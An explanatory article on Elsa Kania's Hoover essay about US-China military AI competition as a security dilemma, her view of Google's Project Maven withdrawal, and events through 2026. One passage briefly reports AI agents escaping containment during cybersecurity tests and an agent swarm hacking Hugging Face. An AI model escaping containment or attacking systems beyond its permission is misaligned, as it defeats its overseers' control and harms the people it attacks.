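# Elsa Kania's "The AI Titans' Security Dilemmas" and her views on technology companies and national security

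## What does the essay say, and who are its "titans"?

"The AI Titans' Security Dilemmas" is an essay about the military use of artificial intelligence (AI) in China and the United States. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese armed forces, wrote it for the Hoover Institution, a public-policy research centre at Stanford University. Most of it describes what the Chinese military hoped to gain from AI in the late 2010s and how far its projects had come. The rest is about the risk that rivalry between the two countries will leave both less secure. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another feel less safe, so both arm.

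When the essay came out, Kania was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, and a doctoral student at Harvard. She still holds the fellowship, and her CNAS profile page, *Elsa B. Kania*, dates her Harvard doctorate in government to fall 2025. She researches China's military strategy, command and defence innovation. She reads Chinese, and many of the essay's hundred notes cite Chinese military newspapers, journals, official speeches and recruitment notices.

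### Origin and date

Kania wrote "The AI Titans' Security Dilemmas" for a project convened by George Shultz, a former US secretary of state. The project's fall 2018 booklet, the Hoover Institution's *Governance in an Emerging New World*, is about China and also includes papers on the country's ageing population, commercial AI industry, internet and development. The conveners wanted to know whether new technology could help China overcome its demographic and environmental problems, and Kania addressed the military side of that question. The contributors met at Hoover that fall to discuss their papers.

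The year on the booklet is slightly misleading. In the text on Hoover's website, Kania cites a newspaper article from January 15, 2019, and the executive order of February 11, 2019, that launched the American AI Initiative, the first Trump administration's national AI strategy. She must have finished or revised the essay some months after the roundtable.

The essay has an introduction and three parts. Kania first discusses Chinese thinking about military innovation, then China's AI projects and their difficulties, and finally the risks for both countries. She promises a "comparative perspective", but nearly all her evidence on actual programmes is Chinese. She discusses American strategy but says little about what the Pentagon had built.

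### The two titans

The titans are the United States and China, though a reader who knows only the title could easily take them for companies such as Google or Baidu, the Chinese search and AI firm. Kania never uses the word "titan" in the body of the essay, so its meaning has to be inferred from context. Her opening sentence is about the rivalry between the two countries. In the last paragraph she calls them "AI superpowers", a phrase from the title of a 2018 book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, and urges them to cooperate against shared threats, such as terrorists with cheap drones. In their letter at the front of the Hoover Institution booklet, the conveners introduce her paper as one on whether there is an "AI arms race" between China and the United States. The term "security dilemma" in the title also fits this reading, since it refers to a problem between states.

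The essay mentions Google only as the maker of AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. Kania does not mention Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 that uses AI to analyse drone footage and other intelligence, although Google's part in it caused public controversy in 2018 and she wrote about it elsewhere. Chinese companies appear more often, mostly as suppliers or partners of the military. She also notes that American and Chinese firms and universities were still working together, such as in the partnerships that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced in 2018 with two Chinese AI companies, iFlytek and SenseTime. In a note she adds that the ethics of these partnerships may deserve debate, because both companies contribute to Chinese state surveillance.

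### How each side reacted to the other

Kania describes the rivalry as a series of reactions, beginning with an American one. China and Russia were building better battle networks (the linked sensors, communications and command systems a military uses to find and strike targets) and weapons to keep American forces at a distance. This worried Pentagon officials, who responded in the mid-2010s with the Third Offset Strategy, a programme that sought to regain military advantage through autonomy and AI. It was called the third because it followed two earlier "offsets", the first based on nuclear weapons and the second on stealth, precision strike and battle networks.

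Chinese strategists closely followed the American Third Offset programme from the start. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party and has no recent combat experience. Kania calls its habit of studying other countries' wars and plans "learning without fighting". In her view, the programme intensified China's own search for new kinds of military technology.

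In spring 2016 AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and Chinese officers drew lessons about command from the result. By April a PLA journal had published a summary of a workshop on the match's implications for military decision-making. In August the Joint Staff Department, which serves China's top military body, the Central Military Commission, wrote that the victory had shown the potential of AI in command and war-gaming. Kania argues that the match also seemed to show China's civilian leaders that the West was ahead, and that worry about this lead helped bring about the state's heavy support for AI. Early American steps towards a national AI strategy in 2016, she argues, added to the worry.

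In July 2017 China's government issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed for China to "lead the world" in AI by 2030. That October Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the Communist Party's 19th congress to speed up military "intelligentization", the PLA's term for rebuilding its weapons, command, training and doctrine around AI. It follows an earlier campaign of "informatization" to network the PLA's forces and run them on digital information. American concern about China's ambitions then added to calls in Washington for an AI strategy, and the American AI Initiative followed in February 2019. In the Hoover Institution summary of the roundtable, the conveners restated Kania's point as a competition that "feeds on itself".

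The dates fit this account, but they cannot show that each step caused the next, and Kania hedges, writing that AlphaGo prompted Chinese state support "to some extent" and that the American plans "appear" to have raised concern in Beijing. The link from AlphaGo to the PLA has the strongest support, because PLA bodies wrote about the match themselves. The last link is much weaker, because Kania cites the executive order but gives no evidence of what motivated the people who drafted it. She also records facts which show that reaction explains only part of what happened, including that China had supported AI research since the late 1980s under a state technology scheme called the 863 Plan. China would probably have pursued military AI in some form without the Third Offset or AlphaGo. Her sources support only the more modest claim that American moves led China to give it higher priority and pursue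 it faster.

### What the PLA was building

Drone swarms are the most visible part of her evidence. China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned defence conglomerate, flew 67 fixed-wing drones in formation, then 119, and then 200 in May 2018. Large numbers of cheap drones could overwhelm the defences of a very expensive target, and the PLA had aircraft carriers in mind. At the Military Museum in Beijing in August 2017, Kania saw a display in which a swarm attacked one. The Chinese air force had also announced a competition for swarms that could coordinate with less human control.

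Kania warns against reading much into the number of drones in a swarm. Ehang, a commercial drone company, had flown 1,374 drones at once for a world record, but that did not make its military capability seven times greater than CETC's. Capability depends on how far the drones can respond to one another and to events. An observer on the ground cannot see this, because drones following a fixed script can look just as impressive as drones that make their own adjustments.

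Work on target recognition drew less publicity, and some of it may have been closer to use. A naval innovation fund had paid for software to detect ships in satellite images. The PLA's equipment department had supported research on using deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, to interpret underwater sound. Other researchers were training neural networks to recognise targets in images from synthetic aperture radar, which can see through cloud and at night. Kania thinks the PLA's missile force and its space and cyber force may already have been using AI to sift satellite data, at least to a limited degree. She points out that such improvements are hard to spot from outside because they don't change how an existing system looks.

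The PLA was also experimenting with uncrewed vessels. The Haiyi, or "Sea Wing", is an underwater glider from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It had so far done only scientific work in the South China Sea, but it is very quiet, and Kania suggests it could help the navy find foreign submarines. The navy already appeared to be using the Jinghai, a surface vessel that reportedly navigates by itself. China was also preparing what it described as the world's largest test site for such vessels, near the southern city of Zhuhai.

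In her most striking example, press reports said Chinese engineers were updating the computers on nuclear submarines with an AI system to support commanding officers and reduce their workload and mental strain. At a basic level, the system might interpret sonar signals. A separate, classified programme, Project 912, was reportedly developing submarines run by AI. The press reports Kania cites for both projects came from one journalist at the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper. She calls the reporting on the system for officers credible, but suspects that news of Project 912 may have been released in English deliberately, as a signal to foreign readers. She thinks fully autonomous submarines were a long way off and that help for human commanders was more feasible.

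Much of the expertise for these projects lay outside the armed forces. Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy of linking companies and universities with the armed forces and the defence industry, and Kania treats its success as a key test of the whole effort. Tsinghua University in Beijing, for instance, was building a military AI laboratory with support from the Central Military Commission, and Baidu had opened a joint laboratory on command technology with a CETC institute.

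### The limits she saw

Kania expected personnel to constrain the PLA as much as technology would. China was short of AI specialists, and the military had to compete for them with a lively technology industry. Reforms to civilian posts in the PLA might help with hiring, and its National University of Defense Technology had opened an academy for intelligent systems. New equipment would also place greater demands on the troops operating it.

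Inexperience could also be an advantage, because a force with fewer established habits has less to give up. China had little practice in flying crewed aircraft from carriers, but when the CH-7, a stealthy drone, appeared at an air show in late 2018, observers speculated that the PLA might become the first navy to fly uncrewed aircraft from them. Kania also rejects the assumption that an authoritarian military will neglect its people in favour of machines. PLA writers emphasise training and cooperation between humans and machines. Some of them nonetheless expected people to move from being "in the loop", taking part in each decision, to "on the loop", supervising, and finally out of the loop.

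None of this was a finished capability. Most of the swarm projects and similar efforts were still in research, development or experimentation, and Kania thought it was too soon to tell whether the PLA would overtake the US military. The conveners put it more strongly in the Hoover Institution summary, calling intelligentization "largely an aspirational goal".

### How far the PLA has come since

By the mid-2020s the PLA was seeking many of the same things. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and checked a large share of them by hand. The PLA wanted software to recognise submarines by sound, to combine satellite radar with video in the search for targets, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. It also made many requests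 for decision aids, which may appeal to it partly because it distrusts its own officers' judgement. Many of the requests were probably for prototypes, since budgets were mostly small and deadlines often only three to six months away. The requests are considerably better evidence than Kania had, because they show that the PLA was ready to pay for specific systems. They do not show which systems worked or entered service, which Probasco and colleagues did not try to measure.

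Public demonstrations have the weakness that Kania identified in 2018. Defense News reported in *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) that a PLA institution tested drone swarms in January 2026. According to Chinese state television, one soldier supervised about 200 drones. CETC had already flown that many in 2018, so only the single supervisor is new. Television footage cannot show how much he actually controlled. Sophie Wushuang Yi, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Defense News that Chinese academics write openly that China cannot, for now, close the overall gap with the United States in military AI.

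The gap in the underlying models looks smaller. The Pentagon's annual report on China's military found that Beijing had been catching up in generative AI, which produces text and images, according to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025). Some of the PLA's progress may rest on American work. Baptista (2026) reported in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

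Good software still has to work inside a military organisation, and recent evidence on this is less favourable to the PLA. Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, drew on interviews with military operators from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and elsewhere who had dealt with the PLA directly. They expect it to have trouble in a major war with joint operations and with targets it has not planned for. Its practice of pairing each commander with a political commissar could slow decisions, however good the computer advice is. They also describe submarine and anti-submarine warfare as an "Achilles' heel" of the Chinese navy, though one it is working to improve. Kania had found the quiet gliders, the research on underwater sound and the decision aid for submarine captains in this same field eight years earlier.

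## Why does Kania speak of a security dilemma and not of an arms race?

Kania prefers "security dilemma" because she worries mainly about what each government believes about the other. In an arms race, rivals build up weapons that outsiders can usually count. Much of the military AI she describes is software in existing equipment, so neither side can see clearly what the other has gained, and each has reason to assume the worst. She accepts that the two militaries are rivals and that an arms race could still develop.

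### Jervis's theory

Kania cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* for the theory. A security dilemma can arise even if nobody wants war, because governments cannot be sure why their neighbours are buying weapons.

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether a state can tell a rival's defensive arms from offensive ones. A fortress cannot invade, so building one need not alarm a neighbour, but a tank can be used to defend or attack. When offensive and defensive arms look alike, a peaceful state has no easy way to show that it is peaceful. Jervis considered the situation most dangerous when attack also has the advantage, which gives each side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

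Much military AI has this ambiguity. Software that finds ships in satellite images can help a navy guard its coast or attack a distant fleet. Kania instead emphasizes how well a system works, which outsiders can't see either. A rival may therefore be unsure of both a system's purpose and its quality.

### Kania's argument step by step

Her argument in the Hoover Institution essay runs roughly as follows:

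1. AI often improves equipment that a military already has, and the equipment looks the same afterwards.
2. Foreign analysts therefore cannot judge the improvement by observation.
3. Because they are unsure of the military balance, governments may overestimate a rival's progress and overreact to it.
4. Overestimates lead to more spending and sharper competition, and militaries may then compromise on safety.

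The first two steps have the best support. Drone swarms are one example, because they may only be following a script. Kania made the point more generally in an early 2020 interview with Gady, *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, where she said that advances in AI "cannot be readily counted or measured" in the way that older capabilities can.

The third step needs more argument, because a government that lacks information can also guess too low. Kania told Gady that she had started her research because she thought the American national security community consistently underestimated China. She later encountered the opposite mistake too. Governments might still tend to guess too high, because they would rather waste money than risk losing a war.

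On the fourth step, militaries do cut testing when they are in a hurry. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. But that pressure came from a funding deadline, whereas Kania's claim is about pressure from a rival. A better match is an order by Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, to build AI into a range of military systems. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he called military AI a race that speed would win. He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that AI does not reliably do what people intend. This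 is almost exactly the trade-off that Kania feared, though a policy statement does not prove that the Pentagon has fielded anything unsafe.

### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Kania. Suppose two states don't intend to attack each other, but neither can be certain of the other's intentions. A state loses 2 units by preparing for an attack and 10 if a hostile rival catches it unprepared. Preparation prevents the second loss entirely. If a state puts the probability of a threat at *p*, its expected loss from doing nothing is 10*p*. It prepares when 10*p* is greater than 2, or when *p* is above 20%, so it can arm even when it thinks there is probably no threat.

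If both states start with an estimate of 15%, the expected loss from doing nothing is 1.5, which is less than 2, so neither prepares. Then A watches a drone display it cannot interpret and raises its estimate to 25%. Its expected loss is now 2.5, so it prepares.

B sees A's preparations and assumes that a hostile A would certainly arm like this, while a harmless but nervous A would do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, B's estimate of the threat rises from 15% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5), or about 26%, so B prepares too. When A applies the same reasoning to B, its estimate rises from 25% to 40%. Each state has now spent 2 on protection against a threat that never existed, and both feel less safe than at the start.

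The example also illustrates Jervis's point about telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. If A had chosen clearly defensive equipment, which a hostile state would buy only half as often as a harmless one, B's estimate of the chance that A is hostile would fall to about 8%, and B would not respond.

Higher stakes can also lead states to arm. Kania writes that if AI revolutionises warfare, the military that masters it first could dominate. If that belief raises the loss from being unprepared from 10 to 20, the threshold drops to 10%, and both states arm at their original 15%, even without a drone display.

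Neither state in the example is hostile. If one were, the other would be right to arm. The political scientist Charles Glaser, whose work Scharre discusses, argued that making a rival less secure can be useful because it may deter aggression. Competing is therefore sometimes rational even though the rival will respond. Kania's use of "security dilemma" presupposes that much of the trouble between Washington and Beijing comes from mistrust and misperception. She asserts this and cites other scholars on it, but the essay has little evidence about either government's intentions.

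### Her objections to "arms race"

Kania made her fullest case against the term "arms race" in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race*, published in Defense One in April 2018. She objected first that AI is neither a weapon nor a single technology. Militaries want it for many uses, including logistics, maintenance, cyber defence and image analysis. She also thought that its effects on jobs and inequality might matter more to national security than weapons would. Finally, private companies did most of the work on AI, and American and Chinese researchers often collaborated.

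If AI were like missiles, governments could try to limit it by treaty. By mid-April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Kania doubted that any major military would accept such limits, and she thought compliance would be very hard to verify. In 2020 she told Gady that she was "absolutely exhausted" by talk of an AI arms race, partly because it distracted Americans from the economic side of the rivalry.

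This is a good case against describing AI as a whole as an arms race, but a weaker case against an arms race in particular weapons that use AI, such as swarms or uncrewed submarines. Kania leaves room for one. In the Hoover Institution essay she calls the concept "inadequate and incomplete", which is milder than calling it false. She also says that worries about an AI arms race cannot be separated from the wider military rivalry. She writes that a "new round of arms racing" could emerge if that rivalry intensified, citing a 2018 white paper from a Chinese think tank.

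### Is there a race?

Paul Scharre, an analyst of autonomous weapons, reached a similar conclusion by looking at military spending. He used a definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, who held that military spending grows by more than 10% a year in an arms race, against a normal 4 to 5%. The United States and China arguably meet Wallace's other conditions, since they are comparable in strength and each plans around the other. But Bloomberg Government estimated American military AI research at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre concluded that there was no arms race and that "security dilemma" was much more accurate. In a later podcast, summarised by Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and spoke of an "adoption competition", won by the military whose organisation can make best use of the technology.

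Scharre's figures show that AI was not driving up the defence budget, but they are less useful for measuring how hard two countries are competing in AI, because software costs little compared with ships and is difficult to count. In a question to Kania, Gady put the Pentagon's AI research at almost $1 billion, apparently for the same year as the $5 billion estimate. If estimates for the more open of the two militaries differ fivefold, little can be said about growth in China's spending. Scharre also leaves out private investment, since most of it does not go into weapons. This omission is harder to justify now that commercial AI firms are increasingly part of the defence sector, as the British think tank Chatham House (2026) found. It also reported that investment in dual-use defence AI, which has civilian and military uses, was accelerating worldwide.

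Other writers keep the word "race" but mean something broader. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Kania cites, predicted in *The Algorithms of August* (2018) that there would be many AI arms races among many countries, rather than one contest between two. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson sees two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. His evidence is the power of the latest models and access to the chips that run them. He and Scharre can both be right, because AI can be a small part of defence budgets while two countries race to build the strongest models.

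In Kania's account, fear grows because governments overestimate each other, but Ferguson thinks China's fear is rational because the United States really is ahead. He compares today to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the Americans had the atomic bomb. His main example is Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Mythos found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used to run firewalls. Ferguson worries that China might try to take control of the Taiwan Strait and Taiwan's chip factories before the United States can use its lead.

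Ferguson cites no Chinese plan for that last step, which rests on his guess that Xi may expect the United States to act first, before China has finished its arms build-up. The fear itself is better supported. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* writes that Beijing worries about American firms developing powerful cyber tools and keeping them from China, while Chinese networks stay exposed.

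Mythos also comes close to Jervis's most dangerous case. Anthropic gave the model to more than 50 organisations, which can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, but an attacker could use the same ability to break in. Ferguson reports the argument that attackers have the advantage for now because they need only one flaw, while defenders must fix them all, though he accepts that defenders may regain the advantage. A security dilemma can therefore be severe even when the weaker side has judged the stronger one correctly. Kania's account emphasises overestimates, so it covers only part of the problem.

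Ferguson gives one example that fits Kania's version well. He thinks that press reports "almost certainly exaggerate" the part AI played in the American war against Iran in 2026, and that they almost certainly frightened America's adversaries anyway. He offers no evidence of how Chinese officials read them.

### The risks she listed

Kania thought that the worst errors could come from systems other than weapons. A system that sorts intelligence or advises a commander can also mislead leaders in a crisis, and she noted that AI tended to make mistakes no human would make. Errors become more likely when a system moves from simulated training to the real world, or when it interacts with an opponent's system in ways nobody planned. An enemy may also deceive it. She expected both countries to add AI to their cyber attack and defence tools, which could speed up escalation.

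Speed is a large part of Scharre's argument too. If one military lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rivals may feel forced to follow, even if the decisions are worse. He compares this to high-frequency trading, in which automated systems have helped cause sudden market crashes. Regulators can halt trading when prices move too fast, but no regulator has authority over states.

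Kania also worried about people outside both governments. Companies were publishing their AI tools openly, and the Chinese firm DJI had made good drones cheap and easy to buy. The Islamic State group was already using drones to scout and carry explosives. Criminals and terrorists could combine AI tools with drones, and Kania thought self-driving cars and smart devices might also become weapons or targets.

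She also saw how AI might make war less likely. Better early warning could make China more confident that it would detect a nuclear attack in time to respond, and so less afraid of a surprise strike. This benefit depends on the system not raising false alarms, which nearly caused catastrophe several times in the Cold War. But Kania told Gady that AI might also make it easier to threaten the nuclear forces a country relies on to strike back, a particular concern for China because its arsenal is smaller.

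### AI's limits and its power

In the Hoover Institution essay, Kania argued that the "present limitations" of AI could cause more trouble in the near term than its potential power. She saw less danger that military competition would produce "killer robots" or superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. In the 2020 interview, she called superintelligence perhaps distant but still consequential, and suggested that "artificial incompetence" was the more pressing worry. This was sensible for the AI of 2018 and 2019, when image-recognition systems could fail badly if someone made small changes to a picture.

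Kania had ranked the danger of people failing to control highly capable AI systems second, but by late 2026 that ranking was out of date. Mythos is dangerous because it is highly capable. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). That summer OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests, according to *Sovereign Agents* by Ben Hayum of CNAS.

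In June 2026, Ferguson cited a median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that language models would outperform human forecasters by mid-June 2027. He also thinks the United States will probably reach superintelligence before China does.

In Kania's defence, her remark was about what military competition would produce, whereas the agents in these incidents belonged to companies. Her concern about errors also remains valid, because militaries now use AI for much bigger jobs. American forces used it to analyse data in the Iran war, in which the Pentagon says they struck more than 2,000 targets in four days, a pace that leaves officers little time to catch mistakes.

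### Cooperation and the talks of 2026

Kania expected little from bans and proposed modest measures for cooperation that rivals could accept without trusting each other. Her model in the Defense One article was the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorised arming or launch of a nuclear weapon. The United States developed it during the Cold War and later shared it openly. For AI, she suggested that major militaries might commit to testing standards and fail-safes or "circuit breakers" that keep people in control. The conveners of the Hoover Institution project recommended unofficial talks between experts and, eventually, talks between the two militaries.

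Official talks did come, but accounts differ on how they began. After President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to establish shared guardrails. According to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*, they signed nothing. Trump said they had discussed "possibly working together" on "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote that the leaders had agreed to start new safety talks, while Lim and Kok say they discussed an official dialogue without formalising it. The May "agreement" seems to have been a shared intention to talk, with no specific commitments.

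In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Trump still rejected new rules in public, writing "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), as Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports. But at their White House summit that week, he and Xi agreed to set up the alert channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The name is weak evidence that either leader fears superintelligence in Kania's sense, because the White House said they had agreed to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)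 explains.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the clearest account of what the dialogue would cover, which Bessent gave on November 10. The two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Just before the meeting, Washington had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. This is a small example of a security dilemma, because a step meant to protect the American lead also gives Beijing more reason to feel threatened.

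The alert channel is close to what Kania had in mind. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it requires the two sides to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. It is less certain that anyone will answer. After American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Talks could also ease the uncertainty at the centre of Kania's argument, and former American officials told Chow that such talks offer insight into China's advances.

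So far, though, the agenda is mostly about advanced AI models, while Kania's dilemma arises from the software in ships, aircraft and command posts. Shared methods for testing models will not show either military how well the other's target recognition works. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, suggested to Lim and Kok that later meetings could cover the weaponisation of AI.

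## What did Kania conclude from Google's withdrawal from Project Maven?

Kania concluded that the Google employees' protest showed a strength of the American system, because the freedom to challenge authority also helps American companies innovate. She made this argument in a Foreign Policy article, *China's AI Giants Can't Say No to the Party*, not in the Hoover Institution essay. As the article's title suggests, Chinese companies don't have the freedom to challenge authority. She published it on August 2, 2018, two months after Google decided to stop working on Project Maven.

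### Google's work on Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract to give the Pentagon AI tools for analysing drone footage. It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, and tried to conceal its part, according to The Intercept (2018). After the news came out in March 2018, Google executives played down the deal as worth only $9 million, though the company expected Maven to bring in $250 million a year. A spokesperson said the software flagged images for people to review and was "for non-offensive uses only", the trade publication CRN reported.

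By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a protest letter. They warned that military surveillance work could "irreparably damage Google’s brand and its ability to compete for talent", according to Discover's *Google Decides Not to Renew a Military AI Contract*. Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported that more than 4,000 people eventually signed and at least a dozen people resigned. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

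Six days later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published AI principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, for other technology that directly facilitates injury to people, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Pichai added that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October Google dropped out of the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

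Kania thought the Maven work appeared to fit Google's AI principles. This is defensible if the software only sorted images for human analysts, as Google said. But Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, described Maven as a programme that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. It is a matter of judgement whether software that finds a vehicle in a video "directly" facilitates a later strike on it, and Kania does not argue the point.

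### Dissent as a strength

Google was hiring people from a growing number of countries. It had AI laboratories in Paris, New York, Tokyo and Beijing and was about to open one in Accra, Ghana. Kania calls this international character a "unique strength" in the competition for AI talent, but she thinks it also "inherently complicates" the claim that Google should serve the US military. Her point is stronger for Google researchers in Paris or Tokyo, who have no particular reason to feel loyal to the Pentagon, than for the company, which is based in the United States and depends on American law.

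The Maven protest was part of a wider movement in which American technology workers also demanded that Microsoft, Palantir and other companies cancel their contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that detains and deports migrants. Kania writes that such open debates are "inextricable from the creativity and risk-taking" that innovation in Silicon Valley requires. This is plausible, because an engineer who can tell managers that a contract is wrong can probably also tell them that a product is bad. But her only evidence is Silicon Valley's success, which also owes a lot to investors, universities and immigration.

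Kania concludes that there is value in a system in which employees can object and companies can refuse. She never says that Google was right to leave Maven. If the work fitted the principles, Google could have continued it with a clear conscience. Someone could accept her conclusion and still regret that Google withdrew.

### The censored search engine

The day before Kania's article appeared, The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly developing a search engine for China under the code name Dragonfly. It would comply with Chinese censorship and block searches on subjects such as human rights and democracy. Kania thought Google's staff might resist this project too.

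Google employees did resist Project Dragonfly, as Kania had expected. About 1,400 signed a letter about it in August 2018, and a few resigned. In July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google vice-president, told a Senate committee that the company had terminated the project. It is hard to tell how much the employees' resistance mattered, because Vice-President Mike Pence and members of Congress had also pressed Google to stop.

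### Thiel's criticism and her answer

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, thought that Google's refusal harmed national security. In a speech in July 2019, he accused Google of a "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military instead of the American one. That August, he argued in a New York Times article, *Good for Google, Bad for America*, that AI is a military technology and that Google had opened a laboratory in China while ending a contract with the Pentagon. He thought the PLA could benefit from anything the laboratory discovered because of China's policy of military-civil fusion.

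Google replied that it did not work with the Chinese military, and the treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said he had found no cause for concern. Thiel also had a commercial interest, since Palantir sold software to the Pentagon and later became a main supplier for Maven. The milder claim that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military is easier to defend, because research and trained engineers can help an army even if the company has no contract with it. General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior US officer, had made that claim to the Senate in March 2019.

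Kania anticipated this kind of complaint a year before Thiel's speech. She accepts that American strategists frustrated with Silicon Valley may envy China's control over its companies, but answers that this control may stifle the companies' creativity and lead to wasteful investment. She wants the United States to see its arguments over AI ethics as part of its vitality as a democracy, and to give civil society a voice in AI policy.

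This answer is about the long run and offers little to a commander who needs a tool now and cannot get it from the company that makes the best one. Google's withdrawal from Maven probably did little immediate harm, because the programme continued and other technology giants had also wanted the work (The Intercept, 2019). How much harm a refusal does depends mostly on whether another company can do the job. Google's staff also objected to helping Chinese censors through Dragonfly, as well as to helping the Pentagon, which weakens the charge of disloyalty.

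### Google's return to military work

In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that supports national security. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, and Google's Gemini was the first model on it.

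Google then agreed to let the military use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compared employees' reaction with that of 2018. Nearly 600 signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000, a quarter of the number who had opposed Maven. Management kept the contract and told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military.

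A former employee who had resigned over Maven gave Nolan two reasons for the difference. Layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power across the industry, and Google had learnt from Maven to restrict internal communication, closing many of its mailing lists and its internal social network.

The contract states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had tried to prevent the deal, said that Google cannot veto uses and has to modify its safety filters if the government asks.

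Protest still had some effect at OpenAI, which, like Elon Musk's xAI, had signed a similar deal before Google. The deal provoked dissent among OpenAI's staff, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have also accepted the "any lawful purpose" terms.

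This counts against Kania's claim about innovation, because Google made dissent harder and is still one of the world's leading AI developers. In her defence, the damage might take years to appear, and unhappy researchers in the United States can leave and start a rival. Anthropic was founded by a group of employees who left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 after disagreements over the company's direction.

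### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic never objected to military work as such. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited some other uses, including mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would fight without human control.

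The dispute began in fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

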